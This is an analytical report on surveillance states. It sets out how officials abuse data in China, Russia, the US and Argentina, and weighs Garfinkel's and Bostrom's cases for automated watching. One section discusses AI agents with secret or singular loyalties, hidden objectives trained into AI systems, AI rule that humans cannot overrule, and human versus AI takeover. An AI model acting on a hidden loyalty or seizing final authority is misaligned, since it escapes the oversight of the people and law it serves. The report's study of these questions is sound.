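# Human-Run and AI-Run Surveillance States: The Dispute over Corruption, Cost and Concentrated Power

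## Surveillance states, the people who run them, and what is in dispute

A surveillance state routinely monitors much of its population and uses what it learns to control behaviour. The usual example is East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, had a very large staff for such a small country. Democracies can be surveillance states too. In *The Constitution in the National Surveillance State*, the American constitutional scholar Jack Balkin (2008) described a form of government, already well advanced in the United States, that collects and analyses information about whole populations to head off threats, govern, and deliver services. He traced it partly to the welfare state, which has to know who is claiming a pension before it can pay one. He thought some kind of surveillance state was inevitable, and that the open question was whether the law would control it.

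The definition above is narrower than Balkin's because it excludes data that a state gathers only to pay people what it owes them. It still includes democracies but, unlike dictatorships, they tend to have outsiders (courts, a free press, civil society groups) who can expose abuses and sometimes stop them.

Administrators are the officials, analysts, police and informants who collect, read and act on surveillance information for a ruler or government. The dispute is over what happens when AI takes on some or all of their work.

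### One piece of information, step by step

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is an unusually well-documented case. Since late 2016 the Chinese government has detained Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims there on a mass scale, and the police have used a program called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to decide whom to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how it works. The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the IJOP, and Cure53, a Berlin security firm, reverse-engineered it. The investigators had no password and never reached the central servers, so they reconstructed the system from the app's code, procurement notices and official reports. Their account shows it roughly as it stood at the end of 2017.

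Suppose that a household begins to use more electricity than it normally does.

The IJOP's data comes from both machines and people. The system monitors electricity use and the movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles across the region, and it takes in data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones. From 2014 the authorities also sent 200,000 cadres from government agencies, state-owned enterprises and public institutions to visit residents regularly, and these cadres type what they learn about each family into apps.

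Software then does the first screening. The central system, which the Public Security Bureau manages, links each record to a national identity number and looks for anything it classes as abnormal. The method seems cruder than official publicity suggests. As far as Human Rights Watch could tell, much of the system consists of simple conditional rules, such as a prompt to investigate a driver who is not the car's registered owner. High electricity use triggers a similar prompt.

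The prompt goes to a local official, who has to find out why the household is using so much power. This step relies on a person's judgement. The official questions the residents and files a report through the app. Supervisors use the same app to assign tasks and score each official's performance on them.

In the last stage, the authorities generate lists of people for officials to evaluate for detention. Police interrogate the people they detain without giving them access to a lawyer, and some end up in a camp or prison. Others are barred from leaving their registered area, entering public places or going abroad.

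It is hard to say how much human judgement counts. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used by governments, including the IJOP, and cite investigations in which simple rules determined who was detained. If that is right, officials' evaluations may often involve little judgement. The system still takes human labour, and one official in Xinjiang lamented that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with its demands that their eyes were red.

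### The principal-agent problem, in both directions

A ruler who depends on thousands of administrators faces the principal-agent problem, which economists know from firms and their managers. This is the difficulty of getting people who act on your behalf to do what you want when their interests differ from yours and you cannot see all they do. The ruler (or an elected government) is the principal, and the administrators are the agents.

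Most obviously, agents can misuse their powers. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) presents a formal model of an authoritarian ruler and the security agency that stops opponents from organising, and distinguishes two kinds of misuse. In "politics", the agency uses its position to win influence, which reduces what the ruler gets from holding power. In "corruption", the agency enriches itself without directly harming the ruler. Yet in the model, ruler and agency are both better off, and the ruler is more likely to stay in power, when politics is the only temptation open to the agency. Opportunities for corruption distort the incentives of the people whose job is to spot threats early. This is a theoretical result, not a finding about any particular secret police, but it shows why a dictator, too, might want security agents to be honest.

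Agents can also decline to use their powers. *Repressive agent defections* (2019) starts its model from the premise that leaders cannot repress alone. The agents they rely on can shirk orders, which weakens the leader's control. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) looks at the bureaucrats who receive such orders. Some believe in the work, while others disagree with the regime or have to answer to the people they are supposed to repress. Some also know more than the ruler about a particular threat, which gives them room to defy an order. For instance, they may know that the tactics available to them will not put down a certain protest.

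Officials can steal or refuse orders because rulers cannot see everything they do. An officer whom nobody watches closely can sell a file or deliberately lose it. Refusal is not always admirable, as when an official ignores a court's order to release a prisoner. Rulers try to control officials by monitoring them, as the scoring in the Xinjiang app does, and by frightening them. During the campaign in Xinjiang, the authorities also detained officials they suspected of disloyalty. Complete control would end both the theft and the refusals, and much of the argument about AI is over whether ending the theft would be worth losing the refusals.

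### Counting the people who must cooperate

People can restrain a ruler by refusing to cooperate only if the ruler needs them. In this report, "concentration of power" means that fewer people than before must cooperate for a decision that binds everyone else to take effect.

Cooperation includes standing aside. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Ten men could not have held off an army, but plotters in such cases succeed when they keep everyone else from coordinating against them, so far more than ten people in effect went along. Big projects need more active help. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and an organisation of that size has to persuade its workers that their work is at least acceptable.

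The measure counts the people a ruler needs to get things done, however kindly or harshly that ruler governs. A gentle minister who can get everything done with three assistants holds more concentrated power than a brutal one who needs thirty thousand policemen. Constitutional checks matter only as far as they work in practice, so a judge who must sign every warrant but signs them all unread adds little to the count. 80,000 Hours is alarmed only by the extreme case, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future.

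### Three ways to run one camera network

In July 2007 New York City announced a plan for thousands of cameras in Lower Manhattan. According to Balkin, some cameras would read licence plates and send alerts about suspicious cars, and officials would be able to block traffic by electronically closing gates at critical intersections. A mayor with a network like this might want to use it to find out who drove to a protest against him, and to keep those people out of the centre the following weekend.

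In AI-assisted surveillance, AI sorts, searches or flags material, and human officials make the decisions. For example, software reads license plates, but a mayor still needs an analyst to run the search, an officer to go through the matches and someone to close the gates. Any of them could refuse or call a journalist, but they could also abuse their access, for instance by looking up a former spouse.

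Most of the systems that Sania and colleagues studied are officially AI-assisted, but that label is accurate only to the extent that people actually make the decisions. Operators of the British police's facial-recognition vans have wide discretion over how to use them. Police who search the data of Flock Safety, a company with plate readers in over 6,000 American cities, must log a purpose, though investigators found that the entries are often vague. Human involvement can also be minimal. The Israeli military said that its analysts verified the targets that its Lavender system recommended in Gaza, but according to investigative reports, analysts spent 20 seconds on the check and confirmed only that the target was male.

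AI staff are AI systems that do the officials' work under a human ruler or government. With AI staff, the mayor types one instruction, and AI agents search the footage, judge who was a protester and who was only parking nearby, draw up the list, and shut the gates when the listed cars approach. No employee is there to sell the footage or to refuse on grounds of conscience. The mayor can still overrule the agents, and a court may still be able to overrule the mayor.

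Much then depends on what the designers made the agents do. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims or follow the rules that its designers intend, but it doesn't determine whose aims those are. A well-aligned workforce might follow the city's law and refuse the mayor's request. It might also have a singular loyalty, meaning that it obeys one person or small group above law and institution. Or it might have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than those it appears to serve. For example, the firm that sold the network could have trained the agents to leave its own executives out of every search. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers have already trained hidden objectives into AI systems, though the examples so far are basic and easy to detect.

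Under AI rule, an AI system holds final authority and no human can overrule it. The system decides whom the cameras look for and who may enter the centre. There may still be a mayor, but one who can only make requests. If the council votes to open the gates, they open only if the AI system agrees. A city could drift towards AI rule without choosing it if its mayor accepts every recommendation. By the definition above, though, the city still has AI staff as long as the mayor could refuse a recommendation and the refusal would take effect.

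Automated governance is a loose term for the use of software or AI to make or carry out official decisions under any of the three arrangements. It extends well beyond policing. Amsterdam built a system called SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud, and during testing its developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applications from non-Dutch citizens and people with non-Western nationalities. Each such mistake is a false positive, in which a system flags an innocent person or harmless act as a threat. City officials dismantled SlimmeCheck after a series of bias audits.

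### The positions, and where they part

Some writers want machines to do more of the surveillance. If software reviews the footage and shows a person only the few seconds that matter, fewer officials see anything they could leak, sell or use against a neighbour. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, has defended a version of this view.

Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation, and co-wrote its report on how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a note that Forethought labels as rough, he thinks it plausible that a human who used AI to seize the world would be worse than an AI system that seized it, because he expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would. In a discussion of the note on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that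 several people there had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover.

80,000 Hours sees the main danger as a few people controlling a large AI workforce. Such a group might take over a government without anyone else's help, and the result could be lock-in, where a ruler, regime or set of values can no longer be displaced. The organisation says this is far from guaranteed but ranks it among the world's most pressing problems.

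Sania and colleagues emphasize systems already in use. In their six cases, choices by developers, administrators and users caused the harm, in democracies as well as autocracies, and the harm did not depend on highly capable models. On this view, automated control is likely to remain error-prone and to have people behind it who are answerable for what it does.

These positions conflict less than they first appear to, because they concern different arrangements. Davidson compares two kinds of takeover, and neither is a working democracy that employs AI clerks, so a reader could accept his comparison and still share the alarm at 80,000 Hours. Someone might likewise welcome software that screens footage in a city with strong courts and oppose the same software in a city without them. The disagreements that remain come down to a handful of questions:

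- How often do human officials abuse what they see, and how often do they refuse an order that they ought to refuse? Every comparison with AI needs this baseline.
- Does AI make surveillance cheaper once the bill includes the people who must follow up what it flags?
- Do false positives become rare as the systems improve, and does anyone have a reason to correct those that remain?
- Whom would AI officials obey when the ruler wants one thing and the law requires another?
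- Could a court, a journalist or an auditor outside the government find out whom they were obeying, and do so while there was still time to change it?

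## How officials abuse the surveillance they administer

The argument for replacing human administrators begins with the claim that they corrupt whatever they run. Proponents say that officials look people up for private reasons, sell what they find, use their powers to suit themselves, and falsify their reports. They also say that secret police work attracts people who will do almost anything to save a career. There is strong evidence that officials search for private reasons and sell information, but much weaker evidence for the other claims. Some of the worst conduct was not corruption, because the officials were doing what their superiors wanted.

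### Looking up people they know

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications abroad, and its staff can search them by phone number or email address. In August 2013 Senator Charles Grassley asked how often employees had deliberately misused this access. The NSA's inspector general (2013) replied that investigators had substantiated 12 cases since the start of 2003. Two more investigations were under way, and his office was considering one further allegation.

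Most of the 12 people targeted a spouse, a partner or an ex. One woman found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair and put the number under surveillance, which captured his voice. A member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and later said he had wanted to practise. In the longest case, from about 1998 to 2003, an employee monitored the phone numbers of nine foreign women without any intelligence purpose and listened to calls. Investigators heard about him only because a woman he was sleeping with told another government employee that she suspected he was listening to calls.

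Reviews of search logs exposed four of the 12, one of them within four days. The agency learned of five others because employees confessed or took a polygraph test, in one case seven years after the search. An employee who said nothing and passed the polygraph would not appear in the letter. Seven of the 12 retired or resigned before the agency disciplined them, and the letter mentions no prosecutions.

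Twelve cases in ten years is still not many for a large spy agency. The NSA's *Report to the Presidents Intelligence Oversight Board 2Q FY 2013* (2013) describes the overall error rate in one branch of foreign collection as "extremely low" and attributes most incidents to human error. But the public copy blacks out the volume of collection, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate. The rate also mainly covers honest mistakes that somebody noticed.

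Police databases have more users and looser checks. Flock's 120,000 plate-reading cameras record 20 billion scans a month, and its 140,000 active users can search for a plate without a warrant. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) found that authorities had charged or accused at least 50 American officers of using plate readers for unauthorised purposes. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers were spying on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Police and prosecutors had not named the targets in the others.

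The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and four in the morning. She noticed that he always knew where she had been, and she paid a mechanic to search her car for trackers. He later told her he had used Flock once. She learned the true figure from a website that collects police search logs. By then a judge had refused her a restraining order because she could not prove that the abuse was continuing. Police eventually arrested the chief, but he died before trial.

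The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists an officer in Lufkin, Texas, who allegedly searched automated licence plate reader (ALPR) data more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. It also includes searches made as favours. A deputy in Hall County, Georgia, ran ten searches for a colleague who had no access, and the police in San Jose fired an officer who had allegedly tracked a victim of domestic violence on behalf of her abuser.

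### Selling what they find

In Russia the favour has a price list. The Moscow Times (2021) explained the slang word *probiv*, roughly "look up", as the abuse of privileged access to databases, usually through one's job, to get confidential information for sale. The sellers work for the police, banks and phone companies. Meduza's *Too much is slipping through* (2025), a translation of an investigation by the independent outlet Verstka, gives prices from people in the trade before and after the authorities began to crack down:

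| Item | 2022 (rubles) | 2025 (rubles) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic details of a phone subscriber | 1,300–4,000 | from 8,500 |
| One month of call and message logs | up to 30,000 | up to 150,000 |
| Passport information | about 1,400 | 9,500, with some sellers asking up to 23,000 |
| Border-crossing records of the FSB, the security service | 2,500 | up to 33,000 |
| Property ownership report | 2,000 | 2,500 |

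Sellers told Verstka that fewer employees will now take the risk. Price changes fit that explanation, since FSB records rose as much as thirteenfold while property reports barely moved. Frightening human staff therefore seems to reduce the supply. But the market still operates, and the figures come from anonymous dealers who may have reasons to overstate prices.

Mediazona (2025) reported that four of seven people arrested in July 2025 for trafficking in data had the same names as employees of the Interior Ministry centre that manages the ministry's databases. Mediazona's *Breached* (2025) describes a separate case in which a Moscow court remanded an alleged owner of a data-selling service who, according to his own lawyer, had a connection to the special services.

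Punishments have been light. More than 94 percent of defendants in such cases get a fine, community service or probation, though that figure also includes phone scammers. A senior police investigator in Omsk who looked up seven people for a retired colleague, apparently as a favour, paid a fine of 150,000 rubles, equal to the top price for one month of one person's call logs.

Leaked databases can come from foreign hackers or from clerks with logins, and nobody can say how much of the data comes from insiders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites counts by Russian data protection companies of 311 databases stolen and leaked in 2022, 420 in 2023 and 592 in 2024, but it links the rise to cyberattacks and to weaker software after Western suppliers left.

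China seems to have a similar trade. Two researchers from the security firm SpyCloud said on The CyberWire's *Research Saturday* (2025) that Chinese cybercriminals rely much more than Russian- or English-speaking ones on lasting access to data sources, often through insiders, whose data they siphon off and sell. Researchers who watch illicit forums and Telegram channels can see what data is for sale, but it is harder for them to tell how many officials supply it.

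An official who learns someone's secrets could also use them for blackmail. Such blackmail probably rarely appears in records, because a victim who reports it risks exposing the secret. The police cases do include an allegation of similar coercion. In Menasha, Wisconsin, an officer allegedly used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had gone to a clinic to end a pregnancy, texted her that he knew she hadn't, and then contacted the clinic to seek her medical records. He has pleaded not guilty. His alleged aim was to control her, not to get money, and such cases are weak evidence of how often officials extort people.

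### Using the powers, and lying about it

Some officials go beyond looking and use the state's coercive powers for their own ends. A sheriff's deputy in Florida added a young actress to a watch list in a plate-reading system and nearly caused a head-on crash as he sped to stop her, according to a police report and his own dashboard video. A watch list sends an alert when a listed car passes a camera, so he did not have to keep searching for her. Police arrested him in March 2026. Officials can also misuse a system to spare themselves trouble. In the Chinese province of Henan, they turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to keep them from protesting.

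Officials who run searches for private purposes usually have to falsify the record, since most systems require them to enter a reason. An officer in Shively, Kentucky, allegedly searched for two cars belonging to the mother of his child 2,048 times between January and May 2026, including 241 times while she had a protective order against him. Morales reported in *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* that the officer gave a drug investigation as the reason, although the woman was not a suspect in one.

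Officers often do not need a plausible lie to justify a search. The Institute for Justice, a law firm suing over the cameras, has an interest in making them look bad, but its findings from a case against Norfolk, Virginia, are specific. Officers entered "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed.

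These officers lied to hide what they had done. A secret policeman might also lie about threats, by inventing a conspirator to meet a quota or leaving out a real one to avoid the work. Officials have an incentive to do this in a system such as the one in Xinjiang, where supervisors score them on the tasks the app assigns. Such lies are hard to prove, because an outsider would need to know who was really plotting, and a regime that convicts people on its informers' word leaves few independent records to check.

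### Who joins the secret police

The trouble may start earlier, with the people who apply. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel (2019) argue that many of those who do a regime's dirty work are mediocre officers who agree to it because they are worried about their careers.

Scharpf and Gläßel studied Argentina under its last dictatorship. Intelligence Battalion 601, a secret police unit made up of army officers, directed the surveillance, detention and disappearance of thousands of people between 1975 and 1983. After the Argentine government published a list of the battalion's members, Scharpf and Gläßel matched it to the career records of all 4,287 officers who had graduated from the army's academy from 1947 to 1975. Of these, 152 had served in the battalion.

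The army's "up or out" promotion system, which forced officers to retire if they were repeatedly passed over, explains the motive. Cadets who did badly at the academy were less likely to get the advanced training that led to senior posts, and more likely to leave at a middling rank. Since officers with good prospects would rather avoid torturing and kidnapping people, those with poor prospects could volunteer for this work, face less competition, and show the regime that they were reliable.

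To test this, Scharpf and Gläßel gave each officer a score based on his place in his graduating class:

score = 100 × (rank − 1) / (class size − 1)

The top cadet scores 0 and the bottom one 100, so the cadet who came 51st in a class of 101 scores 50. The paper then estimates how the probability of serving in the battalion changed with the score, controlling for factors including the officer's branch of the army, his age on entry and the literacy rate in his home province. For an average infantry officer, the probability was about 2.5 percent at the top of the class (with an uncertainty range of 2 to 4 percent) and 9 percent at the bottom (5 to 14 percent). These ranges are wide but do not overlap. The paper calls the difference a 360 percent increase, but the probability rose to 3.6 times the original figure, which is a 260 percent increase.

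The rest of the evidence fits this explanation. Members of the battalion stayed in the army 16 months longer on average than officers of similar class rank from the same cohorts, and they retired at higher ranks. New arrivals with the worst records were more likely to go to the department that did the kidnapping and killing. Inside the battalion, class rank no longer predicted who got promoted.

This evidence is limited. Class rank explains only a small part of who joined the battalion, and more than nine in ten of even the infantry officers who ranked lowest in their class never did. Officers could state a preference for the battalion, but the general staff decided, so the data reflect both who wanted to join and whom the army was willing to send. The data also cover only one country. *The secret police playbook*, a post about the two researchers' later book, describes adding case studies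 of Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and The Gambia, which should help with the last problem but not the others.

A larger problem with using the study to show that administrators are corrupt is that it doesn't measure corruption. Poor grades at a military academy are not evidence of dishonesty. Scharpf and Gläßel also did not check anyone's reports against the truth, so the study can't show whether officers exaggerated the threats they found. Ambitious men who need to look zealous do have a reason to exaggerate, and the paper quotes a Uruguayan officer who said that the authorities rewarded repressive zeal with promotions and postings. But the study's finding is that some officers were willing to carry out terrible orders in return for ordinary rewards, which is what a dictator would want from them.

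### How common is abuse?

Judging by the known cases, this kind of abuse is rare. The Washington Post found 46 cases involving Flock, which has 140,000 active users, or about one case per 3,000 current users. Flock's executives likewise said that offenders are a small share of the system's users.

That figure is a floor, and a shaky one, because the count has depended on how hard anyone looked. The Institute for Justice had found 14 officers who allegedly used plate readers to stalk partners or strangers when IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations* appeared, and at least 47 by the time of the Kentucky arrest. A later copy of its database lists 279 incidents of all kinds. (These include camera errors and wrongful stops, so the last figure is not comparable with the others.)

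A new audit tool is a likelier cause of most of the rise in known cases than an increase in misconduct. Flock introduced the tool in April 2026 as an option and later made it compulsory. It flags suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for the same car or searches by an off-duty officer. KCUR's *A Missouri police department axes Flock cameras after staffer's 'egregious misuse'* (2026) reports that the chief of police in St. Charles County, Missouri, learned of the tool from Flock's representatives and had a case to deal with two days later. In Georgia, Savannah's police fired six employees and DeKalb County's suspended eight, according to AJC's *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (2026). FOX 5 Atlanta's *Inside the Gwinnett County police audit that exposed license plate data abuse* (2026) puts the number of incidents known in Georgia by early September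 at just under 50, about the same as the number of accused officers the Post had found in the whole country a month before.

Before the tool existed, victims and reporters detected much of the abuse. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* describes a Milwaukee officer who allegedly made nearly 180 searches in two months. His department found out only after the people he was tracking looked up their own plates on the public website.

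The tool can expose an officer who searches for his ex ten times a night, but it would probably miss one who looks her up twice a year, while on shift, and enters "stolen" as the reason. In St. Charles County, the audit went back only to 1 January, and the department said the tool did not give easy access to a full history of searches.

Insiders disagree about how much abuse remains hidden. An officer in Niceville, Florida, whose department fired him over 192 improper searches, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" there misused the system. His chief said an audit had found only one offender. Neither is a good witness, because the officer had reason to make his conduct look normal and the chief had reason to protect the department's reputation.

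Outsiders have even less evidence in a dictatorship. A woman in Moscow or Urumqi cannot look up her number plate on a website to see which police officers have searched for it. Officials seem to misuse surveillance in many systems, but nobody seems to know whether the true rate is twice the known rate or a hundred times it. Anyone arguing that AI would abuse its access less often than people do therefore has no reliable human rate for comparison.

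### Abuse against the ruler's wishes, and abuse on orders

Even a perfect count of abuses would combine officials who cheat the state with officials who do what it wants. A Moscow police officer who sells a judge's address is cheating the state he works for. IBTimes' *Kremlin Investigates Russian Police For Selling Security Intel On The Dark Web* reported that the buyers of data on Russian judges and security officials allegedly included Ukrainian citizens. Battalion 601 reported directly to the junta, and its agents kidnapped people as part of their job. One way to tell the two kinds of abuse apart is to ask whether the ruler, knowing all the facts, would want the official to stop.

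Many surveillance systems that alarm outsiders are run by loyal officials. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) describes a Chinese police dashboard for tracking foreigners, which a security researcher found unprotected online. The dashboard has a tab for looking up files on journalists, so an officer who opens it to follow a reporter is using the product as intended.

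Some abuse falls between the two, in that a ruler didn't order it but is content to leave it alone. In *Paradoxes of Police Reform*, Eaton found that after Argentina returned to democracy, electoral pressure put police reform on the agenda but also obstructed it, because politicians relied on illicit party and police networks for campaign money. The Russian data trade ran for years before the crackdown. A source close to the Putin administration told Verstka that the security services had moved against it partly because the leaks were no longer useful to those in power. By then, journalists had used the same market to identify the officers sent to kill the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

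Replacing the staff with software would, in principle, prevent the first kind of abuse, because software has no romantic or financial motive to misuse the data, provided that nobody has given it a hidden purpose. The police in Gwinnett County, Georgia, have tried a more modest change with human staff. Officers who want to search the license plate database must now send a request with a justification to a supervisor, who decides whether to run it. This leaves fewer people able to misuse the data. Hackers can still steal the data, whether software or people run the searches.

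Supervision doesn't help when the supervisor is the one abusing the system. The Marshall Project (2026) noted that the officers accused of tracking people in Braselton and in Sedgwick, Kansas, were both police chiefs. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the chief allegedly watched his ex-wife through the department's cameras and told other officers to track her as well. The town would consider this corruption by an employee, but to his officers it was an order from their boss. If the town had replaced those officers with AI staff that did whatever the chief asked, he would have got his searches with fewer witnesses. The AI staff would have stopped him only if they had put the town's rules above his instructions.

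A ruler who profits from corrupt police, or finds them useful, has little reason to replace them with incorruptible machines, but one who mainly wants his orders carried out has a strong reason to use machines that will follow them. The Argentine junta had to find officers willing to kidnap and kill, and it recruited many of them by promoting men whose careers were failing. Software that did the same work on command would have made those promotions unnecessary without making the people on the junta's lists any safer.

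## The case for letting machines do the watching

The argument for automated watching is strongest under a government that courts and voters can still restrain, where much of the known abuse comes from staff who break the rules. Garfinkel made this argument in 2018 at a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. He thought debates about surveillance focused too much on how much privacy to trade for security, and too little on technology that could make the trade less painful.

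His main example is a bag that may contain a bomb. A police officer without any equipment can open it and see everything inside, some of which may be embarrassing, or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a bomb-sniffing dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog never made mistakes, the officer would learn the one fact that matters for safety and nothing else about innocent travellers. The bag's owner can see the dog and hear whether it barks, so the officer would find it hard to lie about the result.

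Most institutions are in the position of the officer without a dog. A phone company has to know whom its customers call, and from those calls it could work out that one of them is having chemotherapy or an affair. The hope is that software could do for data what the dog does for bags. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Software can examine everything and show people only what matches a rule.
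2. Software has no curiosity, grudge or price.
3. Auditors can inspect its rules and read a log of every search.
4. A government that uses it can therefore get the same security with less intrusion.

The case for automated surveillance requires only that software be less intrusive than the people who would otherwise do the job, which is a low standard. Macnish (2012), in *Unblinking Eyes*, a philosophical study of automated CCTV, mentions that in 2007 Glasgow had eight operators for 420 monitors. With about fifty screens each, operators have to choose whom to watch. He cites the criminologists Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong, who spent 592 hours observing operators at three British sites in 1995 and 1996. Teenagers made up less than 15 percent of the population but 39 percent of the people the operators watched, and 65 percent of those they watched for no obvious reason. The operators singled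 people out 888 times, which led to 12 arrests.

Macnish warns against relying on these figures, which cover only 25 operators and were already old when he wrote. They still show that operators who cannot look at everything will look at whoever seems suspicious to them, a problem with human watching that has nothing to do with bribes or jealousy.

### A watchlist of 1,000 names and a million records

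Garfinkel claims that a government can search data without collecting it. Suppose someone robs three banks, and the police want to know which phones were near all three. Traditionally, they would get the records of every nearby phone mast, covering tens of thousands of people, and look for a number that appears in all three sets. A 2014 paper showed how to get only the names common to all three sets, which might be one or two people.

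Suppose an agency has a watchlist of 1,000 people suspected of violent crimes and wants to find them, and a railway has records of a million passengers. Twelve of the suspects are in those records. If the railway hands over its records, the agency can read the records of 999,988 passengers it has no reason to investigate. If the agency hands over its watchlist, a railway clerk could sell it to the suspects.

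They can avoid both by scrambling the data. Each side first turns every person's identity number into a large number, *h*, using the same public method. The agency then picks a secret number, *a*, and the railway picks a secret number, *b*. They do all the arithmetic modulo a very large prime, dividing each result by the prime and keeping only the remainder.

- The agency raises each of its 1,000 numbers to the power *a* and sends the results to the railway.
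- The railway raises these to the power *b* and sends them back in the same order. It also raises its own million numbers to the power *b*, shuffles them and sends them over.
- The agency raises the railway's million numbers to the power *a* and looks for any that also appear among the 1,000 that came back.

This works because the order of the two powers makes no difference: (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ. In a toy case, a passenger's number is 2, the agency's secret is 3, the railway's is 5 and the prime is 23. The agency sends 2³, which is 8, and the railway computes 8⁵, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. The railway also computes 2⁵, which leaves 9, and the agency computes 9³, which again leaves 16. Because the results match, the same person is on both lists. With a large enough prime, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work back from the scrambled numbers to the secrets.

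The secrets are essential because the agency could otherwise have run every identity number in the country through the public recipe and looked up all the passengers.

| Party | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | Which 12 of its suspects are in the records, that the other 988 are not, and how many records there are | Who the other 999,988 passengers are, or where anyone travelled |
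| The railway | That the watchlist has 1,000 entries | Who is on it, or who matched |
| The passengers | Nothing | That a search took place |

To find out where the 12 suspects went, the agency has to make a further request, which a court could insist on approving.

The method has a loophole. The agency could submit a different 1,000 names from the population register every day and check a million people in 1,000 days. The railway would have to limit the number and size of searches, which it can do because it sees each request arrive, even though it cannot read the names.

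Private matching is a special case of secure multiparty computation, a family of methods that let several parties compute a result together without showing each other their data. In principle, these methods work for any computation. Estonian researchers have used them to look for tax fraud by comparing companies' financial records without collecting them, and to find out whether students who take jobs are less likely to graduate, using tax and education records that stayed in separate agencies. But Garfinkel has stressed that for most purposes the methods are still slow, expensive and hard to use.

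They also require at least one of the parties doing the computing to follow the rules, because if all of them pool their secrets, they can read everything. A railway in a country with working courts might refuse to do that, but a railway whose directors owe their jobs to the ruler probably wouldn't. The mathematics means passengers no longer have to trust every clerk with a login, but they still have to trust at least one institution to refuse to share its secrets.

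### Why Bostrom would watch everyone

Garfinkel worries about too much surveillance, but also about too little, because technology may make it cheaper to kill large numbers of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed this second worry into the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

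His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon out of glass, metal and batteries. Most people would never do it. But if more than one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and didn't care about being caught, that would be over 8,000 people worldwide, too many for civilisation to survive.

Bostrom finds the alternatives to surveillance weak. Threats don't deter people who are willing to die. Censors can suppress a recipe, but someone else may rediscover it. Even halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. If one person could kill everybody, it would hardly matter whether there were 8,000 such people or 4,000. He concludes that a state facing this kind of threat would need to watch its citizens closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing an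 attack.

He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" (the Orwellian name is deliberate) around the neck, whose cameras and microphones upload continuously. AI would classify what the wearer was doing and pass anything suspicious to an official, who could talk to the wearer or send the police.

Bostrom's safeguards resemble Garfinkel's. Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until an investigation needed them. Software and human supervisors would both monitor the officials. In one variant, the system would send an anonymised recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities would get the identifiable version only if at least ten of those citizens thought it needed investigation. That would stop an officer from pursuing a private grudge, but it would do less to protect a minority that a tenth of the population distrusts. Bostrom also suggests requiring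 permission from several independent bodies before the system can operate.

He acknowledges the dangers. Such a system could protect a despot from rebellion or help an intolerant majority impose its views, and people who felt that everything they said was on the record might become bland and cautious. Even if its builders meant well, others might subvert it, or other governments might copy it without the safeguards. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, since there might be only hours or days of warning before an attack. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", where a later government has only to switch the system on, but replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

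Bostrom says he is giving one reason for more surveillance and has not weighed it against all the reasons on the other side. A commenter in the forum thread *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* read the freedom tag as an extreme hypothetical but still urged him to reconsider the passage before publication. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critique of the argument, says that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and questions whether technological development must continue. The first point seems to me too little comfort if one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, but it matters a great deal if using the technology takes a team.

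Private matching, the neatest solution, also doesn't fit Bostrom's problem, because it works when the agency already has a list of names, and his attacker is on nobody's list. To find him, software would have to interpret what everyone was doing. In theory it could do that on scrambled data too, but analysing the scrambled video of a whole population is far harder than comparing two lists.

### Does it matter if only a machine is looking?

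The American judge Richard Posner argued that a computer sifting through records does not invade privacy, because it is not sentient. It also picks out the few records worth reading, which keeps officials from seeing the rest. Garfinkel defines privacy as what we lose when people learn things about us that we would rather they didn't know. This definition supports Posner's view, because it implies that we lose no privacy if no person learns anything about us.

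Macnish illustrates the appeal of automated surveillance with an example. Jessica walks into a shop that sells lingerie and sex toys, and the man operating the street camera is her ex-boyfriend, John. If he were standing in the street, she could see him and come back another day. Her visit would not trigger software that looks only for crimes, so John would never find out unless she appeared in footage that someone later reviewed.

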